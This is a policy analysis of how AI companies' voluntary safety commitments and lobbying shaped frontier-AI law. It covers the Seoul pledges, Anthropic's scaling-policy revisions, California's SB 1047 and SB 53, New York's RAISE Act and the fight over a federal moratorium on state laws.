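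The Seoul definition leaves another gap because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models did better on many tests. That argument is defensible under the Seoul definition, but it would fail under a threshold based on the computing power used in training if GPT-4.1 exceeded that threshold.

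### How companies revised their promises

The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Some companies also wrote conditions into their own frameworks that the Seoul text does not contain. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable".

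Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a history of its revisions. In the entry for October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and explains that the new version extended the limit to six months so that staff would not rush the tests. The extension may well have produced better tests, but it also shows how a precise promise can be loosened after its first small breach. In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

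The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that promise and turned some of the stronger safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the highest safeguards alone.

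Biology gives the first reason some support. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Applying a threshold that had looked precise in 2023 therefore turned out to require judgement.

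In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people had believed. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a pause. They first disliked the revision but came to prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that others would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

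The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

The Seoul text supports the critics on one point. Its promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model makes no exception for companies with reckless rivals. Anthropic could reply that the text lets approaches "evolve" and that it had explained itself at length, but that clause applies more naturally to changing how a company keeps a promise than to withdrawing the promise. Anthropic added in April that it remained free, as any company is, to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

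In return, version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document that outsiders can check more easily. One is a risk report every three to six months, covering publicly available models and some used only internally. The other is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". The company has kept up with both so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has many chapters. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, nearly three months before the target date. A later revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the risk reports. However, Anthropic grades its own progress and can choose goals it expects to meet.

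Anthropic's commitments faced a test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it had met one of its thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models", not on existing ones. Under version 3.0, crossing that threshold committed the company only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Yet on November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

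Anthropic therefore did part of what it had stopped promising to do. This weakens the view that the February revision showed Anthropic was unwilling to slow down. The pause doesn't restore the old promise, because a company that pauses releases can still train models and use them internally. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and one of the main uses of a written commitment is to let them predict what a company will do.

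The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Over the same period, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, and Meta explained its methods in more detail. So companies promised to study more risks but committed to less if they found one. Stelling and colleagues complained that some companies gave no reasons for weaker wording, even though the Seoul text's only condition for revisions was that companies explain them publicly.

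### From pledge to law

METR proposed published safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. After Seoul, governments quickly wrote the idea into law. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice required frameworks from its signatories. California's SB 53, passed that autumn, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and New York's RAISE Act followed. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped from the start such policies would inform legislation.

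On one reading, the Seoul pledge made these duties easier to legislate. By the time legislators drafted them, a dozen companies had published frameworks, so it was hard for the industry to argue that writing one was impractical. The laws then added penalties, which the pledge lacked. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before Seoul, and drafters could have copied those. The pledge's contribution was to spread the practice from three companies to about a dozen.

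The pledge may instead have limited the law to what companies were already doing. The strongest evidence is the Seoul text's clause on thresholds, which let each company define intolerable risk. The EU's code calls for measurable risk tiers, but companies still set them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Lawmakers in both legal systems added regulators and fines but left the thresholds, which matter most, to the companies.

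The British government's reaction also fits this reading. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK still has no law making the commitments mandatory, although much of the delay had other causes.

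The EU is the best evidence against the idea that the Seoul commitments capped later regulation. Its code requires outside evaluators, deadlines for incident reports and specific security measures, which go well beyond the Seoul text and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. The Future of Life Institute also noticed that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the laws seem to have improved the frameworks beyond what the pledge had achieved. To show that Seoul caused the lack of a common threshold for acceptable risk, one would need to find a legislature that was ready to set one before the summit and then changed its mind. The 27 governments that tried to agree on one in 2024 failed, which suggests that a threshold was hard to choose with or without the companies' pledge.

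The first reading is therefore more accurate for the duty to publish a framework, while the gap on thresholds probably has separate causes. But putting frameworks into law may make companies more cautious about what they write in them. Before 2025, a company that broke an ambitious promise risked embarrassment. It now also risks a fine if the promise is in a framework that the law requires it to follow, and measurable promises are the easiest to prove broken. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Other companies could use the same arrangement to keep their most demanding promises out of the document a regulator can enforce.

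## Safety bills in California and New York

A state bill gives a company specific terms to support or oppose. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California, and by late August OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had written to lawmakers about it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The drafts and the companies' letters are dated, so checking whether a company got the specific changes it asked for is easier here than in Congress or Brussels.

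### What SB 1047 first required

The original text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others that performed about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or enabling cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude this had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

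A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in a model had to secure the model's weights, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol was much like the safety frameworks that 16 companies promised in Seoul three months later, but with legal force. It had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe and describe tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review companies' certificates and issue guidance.

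By April the bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It required companies that rented out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of what a model had cost to develop, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill therefore specified all six details before any of the companies' best-known letters arrived.

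Wiener kept amending the bill. By June it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and developers needed a safety protocol but no longer had to prove, before a model existed, that it would lack dangerous capabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered. Like Altman's licence and the first White House pledges, the bill would have applied only to future models. The committee also pointed out that the bill's risk assessments resembled procedures "these developers already claim to implement".

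### What the companies told lawmakers

Anthropic sent the Assembly's Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter on July 23, registering its position as "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was that the state would enforce safety standards before anyone knew which ones worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

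Anthropic proposed that developers publish a protocol but decide for themselves what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against companies that had no protocol, ignored or lied about the one they had, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if a customer had misused the model. Anthropic called this "the core of the proposal". Accepting this liability was a real concession, since courts don't usually hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop. Anthropic argued that AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse.

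OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, six days after a major round of amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported the bill's focus on safety, but that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because of the consequences for national security and competition with China. The letter requested no amendments. It named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widen access to research computing, and fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these bills would impose requirements on developers.

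Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to having the state's Attorney General and a state board enforce the bill, though Wiener could have met that objection only by withdrawing it. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary on the dispute, pointed out when discussing two former OpenAI employees' criticism of the company that OpenAI had never said it would support the bill if legislators fixed what it disliked.

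Anthropic's letter scores 5 on the six details. It loses half a point for not making clear who would check that companies were honest and another half for giving no penalty amounts. OpenAI's letter scores ½, for naming several federal agencies that might do the checking.

Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta as having "concerns". Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). He also objected to the burden on open-source developers, who publish their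 models for anyone to download and modify. Meta had good reason to worry, because it can't monitor or shut down copies of its models on other people's computers. The bill eventually limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but Meta could still have faced liability for other copies.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with the bill, supported it in a post on X, calling the decision a "tough call," Fortune (2024) reported. The post proposed nothing new, and Musk's general argument, that governments should regulate AI like any other risky product, was as vague as anything Altman had told the Senate. But by endorsing a specific bill, Musk also accepted its threshold, penalties and deadlines. Asking a company to take a position on a particular bill is probably the quickest way to get all six details.

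Trade associations supported AI safety regulation in general but rejected the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical" but asked the governor for a veto. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), issued before the Assembly vote, the Chamber had said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. It preferred a national approach, and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments.

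A lobby group cited a voluntary pledge while urging legislators to vote no, which is direct evidence of an attempt to forestall a law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, used the same pledge to support it. After the Assembly passed SB 1047, his office said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Legislators heard both arguments and passed the bill, so most of them don't seem to have thought the pledges were enough.

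### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic's letter listed six major changes and nine minor ones. Wiener's amendments followed on August 15. The table matches the changes to the amendments, using a summary by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*), and the amended text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

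| Anthropic's request | Result in August | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on missing, ignored or false protocols and imminent risks | Partly adopted: fines only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders possible earlier | Loosened |
| Make the quality of the protocol count towards "reasonable care" | Adopted; "reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance" | Loosened, but kept the link to liability |
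| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted: an existing agency took over its main powers, and a board remained | More workable |
| Drop uniform prices for models and computing power | Adopted | None on safety |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Unchanged |
| Protect whistleblowers only on matters tied to the protocol | Refused | Unchanged |
| Expect less exact and repeatable tests | Partly adopted: companies record tests before release, not before training | More workable |
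| Let outsiders test a model before its formal assessment | Adopted | More workable |
| Remove perjury | Adopted | Loosened |
| Exclude authorised military uses and drop the catch-all category of harm | Refused | Unchanged |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the division | Adopted, with a copy to the Attorney General | Tightened |
| Remove whistleblower duties covering contractors | Partly adopted: contractors could use the developer's reporting system | More workable |
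| Exempt fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) below $10 million or 10% of the original cost | Adopted at $10 million, without the percentage | More workable |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly adopted: the bill no longer mentioned deletion | Loosened |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused | Unchanged |

Wiener adopted six requests, partly adopted five and refused four. Of the eleven changes, four loosened a duty, five mainly made a duty easier to carry out, and one gave the public more information. Another reader might classify several of them differently. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", for example, lowered the standard somewhat but also gave companies a test that courts had applied for generations.

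Anthropic wanted the state to take action against a developer that lied about its protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. The August text was more lenient on this point. It let the Attorney General ask a court to order the developer to stop, but allowed a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

The fine-tuning threshold is the best evidence that the letter changed the bill's wording. In June the bill measured fine-tuning only by computing power. Anthropic proposed a $10 million threshold in July, and the August text included it. Anthropic probably didn't cause all the other changes, though. Wiener had told startup founders in July that he was open to abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and open-source developers had been complaining about fine-tuning for months. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener said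 he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Bensinger also wrote in a Reuters article, *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, that Wiener had relied partly on Anthropic's input.

The amendments won over few opponents. OpenAI's letter and the Chamber's floor alert both came after them. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19 that California Democrats in Congress acknowledged the changes but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's construction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) endorsed "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI" but called SB 1047 premature.

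### Anthropic's second letter

Fortune reported that Anthropic declined to support or oppose the final bill. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended text as about "halfway" between the old bill and its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". He still disliked the short reporting deadline and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm, and he thought the rules for auditors could turn out well or badly depending on how officials wrote them.

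Anthropic had not broken its word. In July it had promised support only "if all of our proposed amendments are made", and said it "may or may not" support a bill with some of them. Wiener could therefore have granted fourteen of the fifteen requests without Anthropic being obliged to support the bill. The company had said exactly which changes it wanted but had been vague about what it would do in return. Wiener would have been in a stronger position if he had asked which five changes mattered most and whether those would be enough to win Anthropic's support.

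Still, the second letter probably helped the bill more than silence would have. Amodei told the governor that companies like his could feasibly comply, which contradicted a common objection from the rest of the industry. He also explained that publishing protocols would not be enough, because companies could announce very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". The law, he said, needed a stronger incentive, such as liability.

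### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in risky settings, such as critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

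The objection about size has some merit, because computing power can be a poor guide to danger. But if small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more of them. Biden's executive order did this with its lower threshold for biology, but Newsom's message didn't propose it. Computing power is also a practical measure because a company knows how much it will use before it finishes training a model, when nobody can yet measure the finished model's capabilities.

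Parts of Newsom's veto message vaguely endorse regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". SB 1047 contained both protocols and consequences, but he did not say which ones he would have preferred. Unlike most politicians in his position, however, he asked a group of experts to work on the details.

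### From the expert report to SB 53

The group's leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The report focused mainly on transparency and incident reporting, and within weeks Wiener had amended SB 53 to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) found that the final law included key elements of the report.

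The report had favoured assessments by outsiders, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an annual audit requirement to the bill, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. But the version that legislators passed in September, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*), did not require audits. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law, and the table shows where SB 1047 was stricter.

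| | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish it and follow it |
| A model with unreasonable risk | No release | No equivalent ban |
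| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training, then 30%, for harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Cloud providers | Must check large customers | No duty |

SB 53 also kept protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. It added two useful duties: developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. That office also receives incident reports, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), so the state did not need to create a new regulator. The Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety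 Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Both texts would score 6 out of 6 on the details, but their requirements differ greatly. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. In exchange, the state can now fine a company for breaking its own plan without waiting for harm, which is closer to what Anthropic proposed in 2024.

SB 53 did not address Newsom's main reason for the veto. It applies to models above the same 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that excludes even more small developers. Either he changed his mind about thresholds or he had cared more about the burden on companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement, which stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". That was a better reason to act in 2025 than in 2024, because Trump had since revoked Biden's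 executive order. But a legislator who had read only the veto message would have thought the threshold needed to be redesigned.

### Who got what they asked for

The 15-day deadline looks like another success for Anthropic, which requested it in July 2024. Wiener refused, but 15 days became law the following year. The evidence of Anthropic's influence is weaker here than for the fine-tuning threshold, because the EU had meanwhile set 15 days as the maximum for several kinds of incident report, and Wiener's staff could have taken the number from there.

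SB 53 matches Anthropic's 2024 letter in other ways. Developers choose the contents of their plans, the state mostly polices whether they publish and follow them, and the law creates no new agency and requires no check on cloud customers. Anthropic had proposed lighter rules together with heavier liability. A year later, legislators passed most of the lighter rules but left out the shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Californians can still sue a developer under ordinary law, but SB 53 does not direct courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan.

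Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the final votes. The endorsement is consistent with most of its earlier letter but is in tension with Amodei's warning that transparency alone would be too soft. Critics can point to this tension because the letter is public and specific. They could not criticize OpenAI in the same way, because its 2024 letter was compatible with supporting or opposing almost any later bill.

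OpenAI was more specific the second time, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a narrower provision, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI had not supported the bill, but it welcomed this provision after Newsom signed. Meta called the law a step in the right direction after it passed. Both statements came too late to influence the text, and they committed neither company to anything the law did not already require.

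The two bills support the idea that specific requests give a company influence. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a version of something they had specifically requested, while the associations that rejected every possible amendment to SB 1047 had no effect on its wording. But the associations got the veto they wanted. Flat opposition may be the better strategy for a company that wants no law, and legislators who ask such a company for details will learn little more than that it has none.

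### Early enforcement of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group read the framework as requiring extra protection against the model itself misbehaving, and said OpenAI had released the model without it. OpenAI replied that it had meant this protection only for models that could also operate autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

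The disagreement could lead to a fine, so the Attorney General may have to decide what a company meant in a document that the company wrote and can rewrite. This is a serious weakness in a law that requires developers to follow their own plans. The state could discourage vague wording by interpreting any ambiguity against the company, as courts often do with insurance contracts.

### New York's RAISE Act

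New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. According to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib 2025), the bill placed two main duties on developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to write and publish a safety protocol, and they had to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against an "unreasonable" risk of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could sue for $10 million to $30 million. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because a developer that fully followed its own protocol could still break the law if its safeguards were inadequate.

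Industry opposition came mostly through associations. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. The institute's table lists no letter from Google or Meta themselves. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticised the bill, although Anthropic had asked California for a law on the same subject a year earlier.

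Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. The agreed version resembles SB 53. It applies the same threshold of $500 million in revenue to developers and drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and added an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the result. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

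The December agreement differs greatly from the June text, and company letters explain little of the change. By December, California had passed a law that the industry could accept, which gave Hochul a simpler template. Copying it addressed one of the industry's most reasonable complaints, that developers would have to follow two sets of rules. It also extended to New York whatever Anthropic and others had obtained in California, without their having to ask again.

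### A liability bill in Illinois

OpenAI took the lead in supporting Illinois bill SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill, introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

This was almost the reverse of what Anthropic had proposed to California, where a poor safety plan would have made a developer more likely to pay. Under SB 3444, publishing the reports would help a developer avoid paying at all, and a weak plan might be enough as long as the company was not reckless. Both companies could truthfully say that they wanted the law to require or reward safety reports. Their positions on the bill showed that they disagreed about who should pay for a disaster, which is hard to detect in their general statements about regulation.

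### The "bird in the hand" argument

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote about the RAISE Act because he had noticed that people who wanted narrow laws against AI catastrophes kept opposing the ones that were proposed. He named three writers he respected, Kevin Frazier, who opposed RAISE, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised SB 1047. They objected that terms such as "unreasonable" were ambiguous, that state officials lacked the resources to enforce a technical law, and that compliance would burden small companies more than large ones.

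Salib accepted most of these points but said they applied to practically any law. Every statute contains some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any fixed cost hurts a small company more. In his view, rejecting a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect a legislature to pass it. He thought Congress was very unlikely to do so under Trump, and he called four years "an eternity in the world of AI".

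The disagreement depends on how good the bill on offer is, how likely a better one is to pass, and how much harm waiting does. Suppose the bill on offer is worth 6 to the public, a better one would be worth 10, and no law is worth 0. Rejecting the first bill makes sense only if the better one has more than a 60% chance of passing. If waiting also does 2 units of harm, because models go unregulated in the meantime, the chance must exceed 80%. Salib thought it was far lower. But if the bill on offer is worth only 1 and waiting does the same harm, rejecting it makes sense when the chance is above 30%.

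Critics can reply that a flawed law may be worth less than it seems. Ball and Rozenshtein worried that one state's view of acceptable risk would affect the whole country but might not represent it. Anthropic warned in its August 2024 letter that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole idea of regulating catastrophic risks. If that happened, a better law would be less likely to pass later. Salib answered that both SB 1047 and RAISE were unusually light, since companies chose their own safeguards, private citizens could not sue under either bill, and few startups spend $100 million on training.

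Salib had predicted that if bills like SB 1047 failed, the likely result was a worse law or none, and California later provided a partial test. SB 1047 failed, and within a year California had a law that both Anthropic and Newsom supported. Critics who had wanted a simpler law got one without waiting for Congress. But neither California's law nor New York's frontier law includes SB 1047's yearly audits, its duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. If those provisions were the main value of SB 1047, Salib's prediction was correct.

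His condition also suggests two good questions for opponents of any bill, namely which text they would accept and who would pass it. Anthropic answered the first in detail in July 2024. OpenAI answered only the second, naming Congress. The California Chamber of Commerce in effect answered both when it wrote that no amendment could save the bill, and Wiener would have lost nothing by believing the Chamber in February.

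## The call for a single US federal standard

When OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. From 2025 this became the usual industry response to state bills, and many companies asked for "one national framework" in place of a patchwork of state laws. That phrase can describe very different laws. Congress could create federal duties that override the states' own, set a federal minimum and let states go further, or stop states from regulating AI without replacing their laws.

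The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that a moratorium, unlike preemption, only pauses states' authority and requires no federal standard. The center preferred the approach of the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections.

### What companies requested in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, perhaps run through a remodelled AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would be protected from state laws aimed at frontier models. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and for a national framework focused on national security. It also warned against broad disclosure requirements and against making developers liable for what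 their customers do.

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build its own tests for national security risks, and tighten export controls on chips. It did not ask the White House to override state laws.

None of the three companies named a penalty, a starting date or a threshold at which a developer's duties would begin, so none could score more than 3 out of 6 on the details. The administration had asked for priorities rather than statutory text, which partly excuses these omissions. But OpenAI and Google were noticeably clearer about which state laws to remove than about what should replace them.

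Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in 2023 that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence. In May 2025 he testified at the hearing where Altman called prior approval "disastrous". Axios (2025) reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave pressed lawmakers for minimal regulation and maximum government support.

### The ten-year moratorium

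That same month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the ban as covering laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but sparing laws that made AI easier to adopt. The ban imposed no federal duties on developers, so it would score zero on the six details.

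The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave it without any active oversight. He instead asked for a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, risk-reduction steps and release criteria. His proposal included no regulator or penalty, but it set out a specific duty that Congress could write into law.

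In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort for the moratorium and tied it to federal broadband money for the states. Days before the vote, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) listed four Republican senators who strongly opposed it: Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Four Republicans could remove the provision if every Democrat joined them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

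Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut the ban to five years, but it satisfied few critics. In a collection of objections published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the trade union federation AFL-CIO called the new version "dangerously worse" because it would block even long-standing common law if applying that law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said in its *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the deal would give AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

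The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to lose, and a few days earlier the outcome had depended on about four Republicans. The vote is also weak evidence of senators' views on preemption in general, because they were rejecting a pause that came with no federal rules.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters tried again in late 2025 by proposing to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but Republicans dropped the proposal. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in".

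President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11. Two days earlier, Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, had said he would "rather see Congress sort this out" (Everett, 2025, *AI regulation delays plague Congress*). The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also required Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

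The advisers' proposal, a national legislative framework, came out in March 2026. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) called it a "loose AI playbook" that renewed momentum for a federal law but gave no roadmap for passing one. People at an Axios conference complained that its copyright section was unclear, and Republican members of Congress disagreed openly about AI's effects on voters and children. The framework was another vague commitment to regulate, this time from a government that had already begun acting against state laws.

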